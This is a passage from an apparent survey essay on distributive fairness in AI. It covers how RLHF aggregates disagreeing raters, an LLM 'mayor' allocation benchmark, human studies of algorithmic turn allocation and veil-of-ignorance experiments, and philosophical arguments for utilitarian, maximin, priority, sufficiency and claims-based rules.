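| Each group's favourite answer counts as 0 | 80% |
| Each group's rewards run from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Each group's least-liked answer counts as 0 | 20% |

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare.

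A defender of maximin can reply that developers could collect more than choices. They could ask raters to score answers on a scale with described levels, or measure each group's gain over the original model's answers. Either method gives a usable zero point, though whether the resulting numbers are comparable between people is partly an ethical question. The average can't be determined from anonymous comparisons either, but Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each choice with another by the same person allows a better approximation.

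### Small, noisy and strategic clusters

Maximin can also give a few people control over everyone's model. Suppose a cluster with 3% of the raters values even its favourite answers at only 2, while everyone else could have 5. Maximin would raise that cluster from 1.9 to 2 even if the other 97% fell from 5 to 2. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred answers are most spread out. Careless raters' choices can be spread out too, so maximin may treat those raters as a neglected minority, as the robust training for autocomplete may.

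Developers can limit the damage by setting χ below 1 or requiring a minimum cluster size, although a minimum size would also exclude some real minorities. A better remedy is to find out what the disagreement means. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous choices between two options can't distinguish lasting differences between people from answers they were forced to give. Developers can check whether a preference is stable by asking the same person again, and can find out when people have no preference by letting them abstain.

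Raters may also misreport their preferences. Suppose the developer counts each group's favourite answer as 0, so that maximin gives 80% short answers. If the majority choose the long answer 98% of the time instead of 73%, their learned preference rises from 1 to 4 and the share of short answers falls to 50%. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that raters can gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF. Under another method, which aims to maximise total benefit, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the benefit in the worst case, so manipulation is not a general reason to prefer the sum. Users whose feedback trains their own chatbot have more reason to manipulate it than contractors paid by the hour, who have little.

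### Raters who are not the users

A model trained on contractors' choices serves users only to the extent that the contractors' preferences resemble the users'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group follows an implicit rule for combining that group's preferences, not society's. If 30% of the raters but 60% of the users want short answers, even a perfect average of the raters' preferences misrepresents the users'.

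If developers know what share of users belongs to each group, they can reweight the groups. Maximin depends less on these shares, since a cluster's size doesn't affect its priority once its reward model is accurate. But neither method can protect people who are unlike any of the raters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore asks researchers to state whose preferences define success, and warns that a model can match the overall distribution of opinions while misrepresenting particular groups.

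### A model for each user

In the length example, giving each group its favourite answer raises the average to 5.7 and leaves nobody worse off than under any shared answer. Personal reward models try to do this for individuals. Training a complete model on one person's few choices would not work, so methods such as PAL, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes, learn a shared space of preferences from everyone and then locate each user in it. One simple form is

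reward for user i = wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + wᵢₖrₖ

where the r's are a few reward functions common to all users and the w's are that user's weights. A handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate the weights.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared a single reward with separate rewards for three clusters. Separate rewards raised accuracy from 47% to 68% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The test used only 60 simulated raters, and it scored answers without training a language model on the rewards.

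Personal models remove the need for a compromise when an answer affects only the person who asked. But they still depend on shared components, and developers have to decide which ones to include and whose feedback to collect. If no one's feedback reveals a preference that 1% of users have, no weighting of those components can express it. Training and storing a separate model for each user would also cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to decide how much to spend on unusual users.

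Some choices should perhaps be the same for all users. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Someone has to set the limits on personalization for all users, including those who disagree with them.

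New users also need a default until the system has learned their preferences. In the length example, new users average 4.5 if they all start with long answers and 5 if they all start with short ones. A developer who chose the default from pooled comparisons would pick long answers, and the 30% who strongly dislike them would be the worst off at first.

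## Experiments in which one AI divides work or help within a group

In the cases so far, engineers shaped the division of benefits by writing the agent's rule, setting its reward or choosing how to train it. A language model can also divide work within a group when given only a general instruction, without anyone specifying how much equality it should aim for. Researchers have studied what models do in that situation, how people react when an algorithm decides whose turn it is, and which rule people choose for an AI assistant when they don't know whom it will help.

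### A language model as mayor

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, asked 20 language models to act as the mayor of a small town with a large project. The mayor gives each task to one of 12 members, smaller models of varying ability. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining facts from several sources. Only the chosen member earns a commission, whether or not it succeeds. If it fails, the mayor can give the task to another member. Each of the 63 runs has 50 tasks and takes about 100 assignments. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same members tend to do well throughout a run, which gives a mayor aiming for efficiency a reason to keep choosing them.

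The score multiplies equality by return on cost:

score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × (total reward / total cost)

The Gini coefficient here measures inequality in the number of tasks members received, and cost is roughly the computing time they used. If k of the 12 members share all the tasks equally, the first factor is k/12.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
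| Members with the highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and the two rules at the top of the table beat all 20. GPT-5-High divided the work about as unequally as if five members had shared all of it. Skill at conversation did not predict how well a model did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, joint first on Chatbot Arena at the time, came 19th, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 was only 25th on Chatbot Arena.

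Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the highest return any model achieved was 69.46, little more than half of what the efficiency rule achieved. A different view of how to balance equality and return can't explain the low scores either. If a mayor used the fewest-tasks rule for half the assignments and the efficiency rule for the other half, and both rules completed a similar share of tasks, equality would be about 0.6 and the return about 59. This crude mixture would match or beat the best-scoring model on both measures.

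One possible reason is that the models relied on the standard test results that the mayor sees for each member at the start. GPT-5-High's assignments followed these results more closely than DeepSeek-V3-0324's did (correlations of 0.80 and 0.56), although a member with high scores can be expensive to run. This is at most part of the explanation, because the two models' assignments followed the members' actual returns about equally closely (0.74 and 0.76).

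### What the task count leaves out

The recipients in this benchmark are programs, so they have no needs and gain nothing from a commission. Shi and colleagues count each task as welfare because they treat it as a job opportunity. For people, a task also takes effort, so someone who gets most of the work may be overloaded rather than well off.

Another difficulty is that members earn the commission even when they fail, so their combined pay depends little on who gets the work. A mayor who cared only about that total would have almost no reason to favour the productive members. The return on cost measures what the town gains, so the benchmark is closer to a conflict between an employer's output and equality among the staff. In ARMMAN's programme, by contrast, calling the women who gain most raises the recipients' own total benefit.

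The models were told to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" but were not given the formula. The results therefore don't show what a model does when nobody mentions fairness. The formula also doesn't penalise an efficient but deeply unequal strategy as heavily as its designers suggest. The efficiency rule outscored every model, even though it concentrated the work about as much as if three members had shared it all.

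Shi and colleagues kept only the three most recent turns in each model's input, to limit its length. A model could still easily identify the member with the fewest tasks, because the feedback after every assignment included a table of each member's task count and return, along with the current Gini coefficient. But it lost its own earlier reasoning, which would make it harder to carry out a plan such as trying every member twice before settling on favourites. Because the table supplied the task counts, the benchmark gives little information about whether a model can remember by itself whom it has neglected.

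### Threats, rewards and shorter answers

The researchers then added a sentence or two to the instructions for ten of the models. Warning the mayor that unfairness risked dismissal raised the equality factor by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6.3. Suggesting that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position had a similar effect. Appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03.

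Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. However, the threat and the promised reward both came with a direct order ("You must be fair") and the moral appeals did not, so the order alone may explain the difference. The best score with any of these prompts was 34.73, below that of the fewest-tasks rule.

Limiting the length of the models' answers made their allocations less equal. DeepSeek-V3's equality factor fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could give only one sentence of reasoning. With this limit, inequality rose for eight of nine models, while the return rose for five and fell for four. The researchers describe the change as a shift towards utilitarianism, in which returns improve as equality falls, but this doesn't fit the four models whose returns fell. For those four, less reasoning seems to have produced worse allocation by either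 standard. A company that shortened its agent's reasoning to save money could therefore unintentionally change who gets the work.

### Choosing a division and judging one's own share

All 20 models on the leaderboard date from 2025 or earlier. Two other studies, one published before the benchmark and one after it, examined somewhat different abilities. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models of the GPT-4o generation for the fairest way to divide a few goods among people who valued them differently. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study.

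One of their examples has three goods and two people, here called Dev and Ella. Dev values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ella values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving Dev the third good, giving Ella the first and throwing the second away leaves both with 35. Giving Dev the first good and Ella the other two leaves Dev with 45 and Ella with 65, which is better for both but less equal. Giving Dev the first and third goods and Ella the second produces the largest total, with 80 for Dev and 40 for Ella.

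People often preferred the most equal division available. The models rarely proposed it unless it also met another standard, such as leaving nobody preferring someone else's share. But when the researchers listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal ones. Their earlier answers may therefore reflect difficulty finding an equal division more than a preference against it. A model acting as mayor could produce a poor result for the same reason.

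In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra and several older models. Each model played a pirate who was told its share of a ten-item treasure split four ways. It then either said whether the share was acceptable or chose whether to swap with another pirate. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people asked the same questions. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. The models generally applied stricter standards of fairness than people did and, unlike people, almost never accepted a swap that would help someone else at their own expense.

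This experiment tests judgement about a share, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.6-Terra would divide work among others. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't use a model in place of the recipients to check whether they will find a division fair.

### Taking turns at Tetris

People's reactions matter for an agent that has to work with the same group for a long time, because someone who feels badly treated may stop cooperating. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, using a version of Tetris in which two people play on one board. An algorithm decides who controls the next seven falling blocks. It starts with no information about which player is better, so it has to learn this while trying to achieve a high team score.

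The algorithm is a multi-armed bandit, a simpler relative of the model that SAHELI used. It gives the next turn to the player with the higher value of

average score per turn + 2√(ln T / n)

where T is the length of the game in turns (30 here) and n is the number of turns the player has had. The second term is larger for a player who has had few turns, since the algorithm knows less about that player's skill. Left alone, it would give a weaker player fewer and fewer turns as the evidence accumulated. The researchers therefore guaranteed each player a minimum share. With a minimum of 25%, each player has one fixed turn in every four, and the algorithm awards the other two. With 33% it awards one turn in three, and with 50% the players get equal numbers of turns.

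The analysis covered 282 of the 290 people recruited online. Among the weaker players in each pair, those with a 33% guarantee trusted the system more than those with a 25% guarantee (p = 0.037). Those given equal turns also trusted it more than the 25% group, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). The paper gives p = 0.025 for the overall test across the three groups, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to p = 0.045, which is close to the significance threshold.

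Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three guarantees. Some players thought it reasonable for the better player to get more turns, since the aim was a high team score. Within the 25% group, weaker players rated their own allocation at 3.97 out of 7 and stronger players rated theirs at 4.82. This difference was significant, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

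Giving the weaker player more turns did not measurably reduce the team's score. The median score was higher when turns were shared more equally, but not significantly. This may be because weaker players who got few turns tried less hard, since they scored less per turn in the 25% group.

The game was also too short for the algorithm to favour skill strongly. Under its formula, a player who has had 20 turns gets the next one ahead of a player who has had 10 only if the first player's average is at least 0.34 higher, on a scale meant to have a maximum of about 1. In pilot games, an algorithm with no guarantee divided the turns much as the one with a 25% guarantee did. The experiment therefore can't show how much equality lowers a group's performance when an agent has had months to learn who is more productive.

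### When one player gets nine turns in ten

*The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2022) later tested a much larger inequality. In the experiment, 116 pairs played Tetris with turns split either equally or 90% to 10%. The program chose the favoured player at random rather than by skill. The researchers told some pairs that an AI system was allocating the turns and others that a person was, although an algorithm always did it.

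| Measure | Fewer turns | Equal turns | More turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the division (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the process (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to the other player (1 to 7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to the allocator (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |

Players with fewer turns felt more distant from their partner, even though the partner had no control over the division. An agent's decisions can therefore affect how the people it serves see each other. Believing that the allocator was human did not significantly affect how fair players thought it was. That belief did affect how dominant the favoured players thought their partners were, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of this effect.

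This time the unequal teams scored higher, averaging 896 compared with 548 for the equal ones. The statistical support for this advantage is unclear. When players believed the allocator was an AI, the printed regression estimate is 194 with a standard error of 175. It is marked as highly significant, but those numbers don't justify that. If the advantage is real, it can't come from choosing better players. It may come from changing control less often, since control could change after every block. In the earlier experiment each turn lasted seven blocks, long enough to carry out part of a plan. An agent that shares work equally might therefore lose less by giving people longer turns than by switching constantly between them.

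People may also judge an allocation while it is still under way. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people played Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped both players. Participants rated the helper's fairness at 3.48 out of 5 after a game with equal help, but at about 1.6 when it supported only one player for either half of a two-minute game. When the one-sided help came first, ratings had fallen to 1.92 by the middle of the game. They were only 2.22 at the end, after a minute of equal help that didn't make up for the earlier gap.

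Participants the robot favoured gave somewhat higher ratings than those it neglected, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The equal game always came first, so the order of play could explain part of the fall. The competitor was also a robot, and people might be less troubled by an advantage over a machine than over a colleague, or might justify it differently.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's position

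People who know what share a rule gives them have a stake in that rule. John Rawls proposed a thought experiment to remove that stake, in which people choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an experiment about an AI assistant.

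Participants played a game in which four players harvested trees, each in a separate field. Some fields had many trees and others few, and players expected a bonus that grew with their harvest. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that added to the harvest. Under one rule, the assistant collected as many trees as possible, so it helped in the dense fields. Under the other, it helped the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Half the participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose after.

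The researchers ran five versions with 2,508 people and compared the odds of choosing to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a share of 50% to 72%.

| Study | Change from the basic version | Participants | Odds ratio, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | None, but a larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested trees in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
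| 4 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Rules called only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

The 9.3 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, DeepMind's own summary, Gabriel and McKee (2023) show in a chart that almost three quarters of those behind the veil chose to help the worst off. They describe the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but the paper reports no significant effect in the fifth. Participants in that version still saw charts of who would get what, so the word "disadvantaged" may have contributed to the effect in the other versions. The fifth version's sample was also small enough that it could have missed a real effect.

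After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They focused on people who had benefited from their first choice but would no longer benefit from it. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst off kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their position kept to their choice.

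Weidinger and colleagues see this as evidence that the veil leads to choices people continue to endorse, but some of the gap probably comes from who was in each group. A person who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the worst off just for the money, and would then switch after moving to a rich one. The veil may separate principled choices from selfish ones without making anyone more principled. Repeating the choice also had no consequences for participants, because the second round never took place.

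When asked to explain their choices, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than other participants in most of the studies. In study 1, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This counts against the view that people choose to help the worst off only as insurance against getting a bad field. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and may have been justifying choices made on other grounds. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where participants knew that no other person would benefit, so concern for the other players can't be the whole explanation.

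### What a choice made in ignorance can justify

Choosing a rule from behind the veil addresses one complaint, that whoever picked the rule did so to suit themselves. If a player with a dense field objects to getting no help, the operator can reply that people who might have had any of the four fields preferred this rule. This is useful for an agent that serves many users, because its developers and heaviest users usually know which rule would favour them.

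It doesn't follow that the rule is right. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence of this kind can't conclusively settle a question about values. About a quarter of the people behind the veil in the DeepMind chart preferred the larger harvest. They knew as little about their positions as the majority did, so impartiality gives no reason to discount their view. The users of a real service haven't agreed to the rule either. The participants were UK residents who took part online for an average of about 11 to 21 minutes, depending on the version. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

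People's choices also depend on which rules they are offered. Someone might give up a tenth of the total harvest to help the worst-off player but refuse to give up half, and a choice between two rules can't show how much that person would give up. Norman Frohlich and colleagues, in earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, found support for a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and otherwise raises the total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering people such mixed rules for AI assistants, along with rules that give everyone equal benefit or equal time.

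## The arguments for total benefit, for the worst off and for equal shares

Philosophers and economists have argued for each of the main rules from basic principles rather than from experiments on which rule people prefer. One example shows where they disagree.

Suppose an advice charity's AI agent has ten hours left this month to help three users with debt problems. A scale from 0 to 100 measures how well each user's life is going. Each point is an equal benefit, so a rise from 9 to 10 helps someone as much as a rise from 99 to 100.

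| User | Level now | Gain per hour of the agent's time |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 1 |
| Omar | 24 | 4 |
| Lena | 50 | 5 |

Ruth is the worst off, and her debts are so complicated that an hour's work on them achieves little. Lena is already doing fairly well and gains the most from each hour.

### Total benefit

A utilitarian would give Lena all ten hours. The levels become 10, 24 and 100, and their total of 134 is the highest possible. The best-known formal argument for adding up benefits comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, has three premises:

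- Each person's preferences between gambles follow the standard rules of rational choice, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society's preferences between gambles follow the same rules.
- Society's ranking depends only on how well each person can expect to do, and it improves when someone can expect more and nobody less.

Together these premises imply that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. To see why, suppose two people's utilities could be (8, 0) or (0, 8), and these outcomes are equally good. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 4, the same as they would get for certain from (4, 4), so by the third premise the toss is as good as (4, 4). By the second premise, the toss is also as good as either of its outcomes. So (8, 0) is as good as (4, 4), although it leaves one person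 with nothing.

The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the theorem allows some people's utility to count for more than others'. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi further argued that someone judging a society impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being any person in it, and would then want average utility to be as high as possible.

The main objection to the utilitarian sum is that it ignores who gains. In the example, Lena gets everything, although she is already the best off of the three. Utilitarians reply that money and help usually do more for people who have less, so maximising the total tends to favour the badly off. But this depends on the facts, and in the example help does more for Lena than for the other two.

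Defenders of the theorem can also ask critics which premise they reject. Diamond's coin-toss example is an argument against the second premise. Other critics question the link between the theorem and well-being, because its utilities describe what people would choose when facing risks. If someone turns down good bets out of caution, their utilities reflect that caution as well as the benefits, so the sum of utilities no longer measures total benefit.

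### The worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued for the difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Designers who want a formula for it usually use maximin, which gives Ruth all ten hours. The levels become 20, 24 and 50, and the agent's work produces 10 points of benefit when it could have produced 50.

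Rawls didn't intend the principle for decisions like this. Parfit (1995) lists three limits on it in *Equality or Priority?*. It applies only to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, and it works alongside other principles that require equal liberty and equality of opportunity. It also concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, so it doesn't guarantee anything to each individual. A debt adviser is not part of the basic structure, although an agent that decided who received state benefits would come closer.

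Maximin is hardest to accept when the worst-off person gains almost nothing. If each hour raised Ruth's level by only 0.01, maximin would still give her all ten hours, so she would gain a tenth of a point and Lena would miss out on 50. Rawls discussed a similar case, in which a penny for the poorest decides whether others may gain a billion dollars. He replied that his principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities. He expected the fortunes of different groups to rise and fall together in a society that also met his other principles, so trades this extreme would not arise. He added that social justice is not about allotting a stock of goods among given individuals.

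That reply defends Rawls's theory, but it doesn't support using maximin for a single service. An agent with ten hours and three users does have a fixed stock to divide among them, and Ruth's level and Lena's need not rise together. Trades of this kind can then happen, as Killian and colleagues' simulations of maximin showed.

### Priority without equality

Parfit begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and another with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel thought helping the second child was more urgent, but that a large enough gain for the first could outweigh that urgency.

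Parfit developed this thought into the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. One way to put numbers on it is to divide each point of benefit by the person's current level. An hour for Ruth is then worth 1/10, or 0.10, and an hour for Lena is worth 5/50, also 0.10. An hour for Omar is worth 4/24, or about 0.17, so he gets the first four hours. These bring him to 40, where an hour for him is also worth 0.10, so the three share the remaining six hours equally. Ruth ends up with two hours, Omar with six and Lena with two. Nash welfare applied to people's levels gives the same answer.

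If the designer divides by the square of the level instead, Ruth gets 7.3 hours, Omar 2.7 and Lena none. Parfit accepted that the view doesn't settle how much priority to give the worse off, and that people have to use their judgement.

The Priority View differs from the view, held by some egalitarians, that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. To make the three users equal, the agent would have to spend its ten hours raising Ruth to 20 and then make Omar 4 points and Lena 30 points worse off. No serious egalitarian recommends this, but if inequality is bad in itself, the result must be better in one respect, even though making Omar and Lena worse off helps nobody. Parfit called the objection to this implication the Levelling Down Objection.

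The Priority View avoids the objection because it concerns how well off people are in absolute terms. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anybody lives lower down. Ruth's need is urgent because she is at 10, and it would be just as urgent if Omar and Lena were at 10 too. On this view, a misfortune that brought them down to her level would not make the outcome better in any way.

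Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is in one respect an improvement. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that the objection can be resisted. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, because he doesn't think equality is all that matters. He also denies that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. For example, it seems bad if mass murderers live better than saints, even if no one is worse off as a result.

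More moderate egalitarians say that levelling down always makes things worse on balance, because the losses outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) replied that a moral theory must reach the correct overall verdict and also be right about which facts make an outcome better. This disagreement has little effect on what an agent should do, since neither side would want it to level down. But a designer who judges an agent only by the gap between users takes a position that even moderate egalitarians reject.

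In 2009, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected to the Priority View using cases that involve only one person. Suppose Ruth is the agent's only user, and next month she is equally likely to be at 10 or at 50. The agent can prepare a plan that gives her 5 points if she is at 10, or one that gives her 8 points if she is at 50. The second plan has the higher expected benefit, 4 points against 2.5. Dividing benefits by levels favours the first, so the agent would act against Ruth's expected interests even though no other user has a competing claim. A defender could apply the weights to expected levels instead, but with several users that brings back the problem of the coin toss that always leaves somebody with nothing.

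### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether people have enough. If everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, with only forty units available. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but if eight people got five units each, those eight would live. Frankfurt thought that when there isn't enough for everyone, as many people as possible should have enough.

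Suppose a level of 40 is enough in the debt example. Lena is already above it, and Omar reaches it after four hours, but Ruth would need thirty. If the agent's only aim were to maximize the number of people with enough, the remaining six hours would make no difference. If it also aimed to reduce shortfalls, it would spend them on Ruth and raise her to 16.

The threshold is the weak point of trying to give as many people as possible enough. If the threshold is 40, raising one person from 39 to 40 matters more than raising another from 10 to 39, and benefits above 40 count for nothing. Frankfurt's definition of "enough" makes the second problem less serious. He says a person has enough if it is reasonable for them to be content with having no more, so benefits above the threshold meet no pressing need. Some tasks also have a real threshold. A voter who knows the deadline and the identification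 rules can vote, and a debt application that is nine tenths finished may achieve nothing.

### Equal shares, claims and lotteries

Other egalitarians favour equal shares on what Parfit called deontic grounds, which concern what people ought to do rather than which outcomes are better. Some of them see nothing to correct when nature distributes goods unequally. But when someone hands goods out, they think unequal shares can be a sign of favouritism, so shares should be equal unless there is a reason for them not to be. The charity is handing out its agent's time, so on this view it would start by giving each of the three users three hours and twenty minutes, even if they never learn of one another.

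Broome (1991) proposes in *Fairness* when shares should be unequal. He calls a reason to give someone a good a claim if it is a duty owed to that person. Claims can come from need, rights or a debt of gratitude, among other sources. On his view, fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". If Ruth's, Omar's and Lena's claims have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, they get five, three and two hours.

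| Rule | Hours for Ruth, Omar, Lena | Final levels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 24, 100 | 134 |
| Maximin | 10, 0, 0 | 20, 24, 50 | 94 |
| Priority (benefit divided by level) | 2, 6, 2 | 12, 48, 60 | 120 |
| Sufficiency (40 is enough) | 6, 4, 0 | 16, 40, 50 | 106 |
| Equal hours | 3⅓ each | 13.3, 37.3, 66.7 | 117.3 |
| Claims of 5, 3 and 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 15, 36, 60 | 111 |

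Proportional shares are impossible when a good is indivisible. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, a defence of Broome's theory of fairness, Piller explains that the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither, because fairness in Broome's sense is purely comparative. Withholding the dose would usually be wrong, since claims also give people a reason to satisfy them and the medicine does some good. A lottery is a compromise. It gives both patients the same chance but only one of them the medicine, so it is fairer than simply picking somebody and less fair than withholding the dose.

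The benefits can also be large enough to justify ignoring fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness.

When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery that gives people with stronger claims a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible. If one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, he sees no reason to take even a one in a thousand risk that it goes to the second. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because fairness depends on the outcome as well as the procedure.

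Suppose two people have claims to the same good, and the unfairness of an outcome equals the strength of the claim that goes unmet. With claims of 9 and 1, giving the good to the stronger claimant leaves an unfairness of 1. A lottery with odds proportional to the claims leaves 1.8 on average, because it sometimes neglects the much stronger claim. With claims of 5.1 and 4.9, the figures are 4.9 for giving the good to the stronger claimant and 5.0 for the lottery. In that case the lottery makes the outcome only slightly less fair on average, and it gives the weaker claimant a real chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can measure claims finely enough to set the odds. Sharadin (2016) disputes this objection in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*.

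Broome's account of fairness differs from maximising a welfare function. Any welfare function that satisfies monotonicity ranks giving the dose to one patient above giving it to neither, while Broome's fairness ranks giving it to neither higher. A function of final benefits also gives the same score whether a doctor hands the dose to a friend or the friend wins it in a lottery, because it contains no information about why anyone should get the dose. An agent that followed Broome would need a record of its users' claims as well as a forecast of their gains, and someone would still have to weigh fairness against the good the agent could do.

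### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Every rule in the table except equal hours depends on comparing people, but the comparisons differ. Total benefit requires comparing gains, so if an hour is really worth 3.9 points to Lena instead of 5, all ten hours go to Omar. Maximin requires knowing who is worst off. The same mistake about Lena's gains wouldn't change its choice, but if Ruth were really at 30, the agent would start with Omar. The priority and sufficiency rules use both kinds of information, while Broome's account compares claims instead.

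In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng notes that many modern economists reject comparisons of how much people's utility changes, then defends such comparisons. Ng borrows the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If one such increment counts equally for everyone, it provides a common unit. But people who notice finer differences would then count for more, and nobody has a practical way to count the increments for thousands of users.

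Designers therefore use a substitute, such as SAHELI's weeks of listening or VTC's weighted tokens. Dividing hours or tokens avoids comparing people's benefits, but it still affects who benefits. With equal hours, Lena gains 16.7 points and Ruth gains 3.3. An operator who can't say whether those figures are comparable has a good reason to default to equal hours. That reason is weaker when the differences are obvious, such as when one person faces eviction and another wants a neater budget.

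### Whether low gain, high cost or payment weakens a claim

Ruth's slow progress counts against her under the utilitarian sum and doesn't matter under maximin. On the Priority View, it lowers the value of giving her an hour, but her low level raises that value. Utilitarians also favour helping the badly off when they are easy to help, but the Priority View gives them extra weight even when they are harder to help, which Parfit thought made it distinctive.

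On Broome's account, the answer depends on what people have a claim to. Piller gives the example of whether young patients should have priority over old ones. The young have the stronger claim if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if the claim is to treatment when ill. Similarly, if the charity's users have a claim to the agent's time, Ruth's rate of gain is irrelevant. If they have a claim to a tolerable standard of living, Ruth's is the strongest because she is furthest from it. Lena's claim comes first only if users have a claim to whatever the agent can achieve for them.

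The reason someone gains little may also matter. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses Oregon's plan for rationing medical treatment and how it dealt with disabilities. A rule that ranks treatments by the health they produce can put disabled patients last because they will still be disabled afterwards, so their existing disadvantage becomes a reason to give them less care. A similar problem arises if Ruth gains little because the agent works badly in her language. That is a fault in the service, and giving her lower priority because of it would add to the disadvantage she already has.

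The case is less clear if she gains little because she ignores the agent's letters. Parfit describes a line of thought that asks whether inequalities are just luck, first those due to natural resources, then those due to talent, then those due to effort. Most egalitarians stop objecting once an inequality results from people's choices. Some still object, because the ability to make an effort may itself be a matter of luck. An agent usually can't tell why someone didn't reply, which is a practical reason not to treat silence as a choice.

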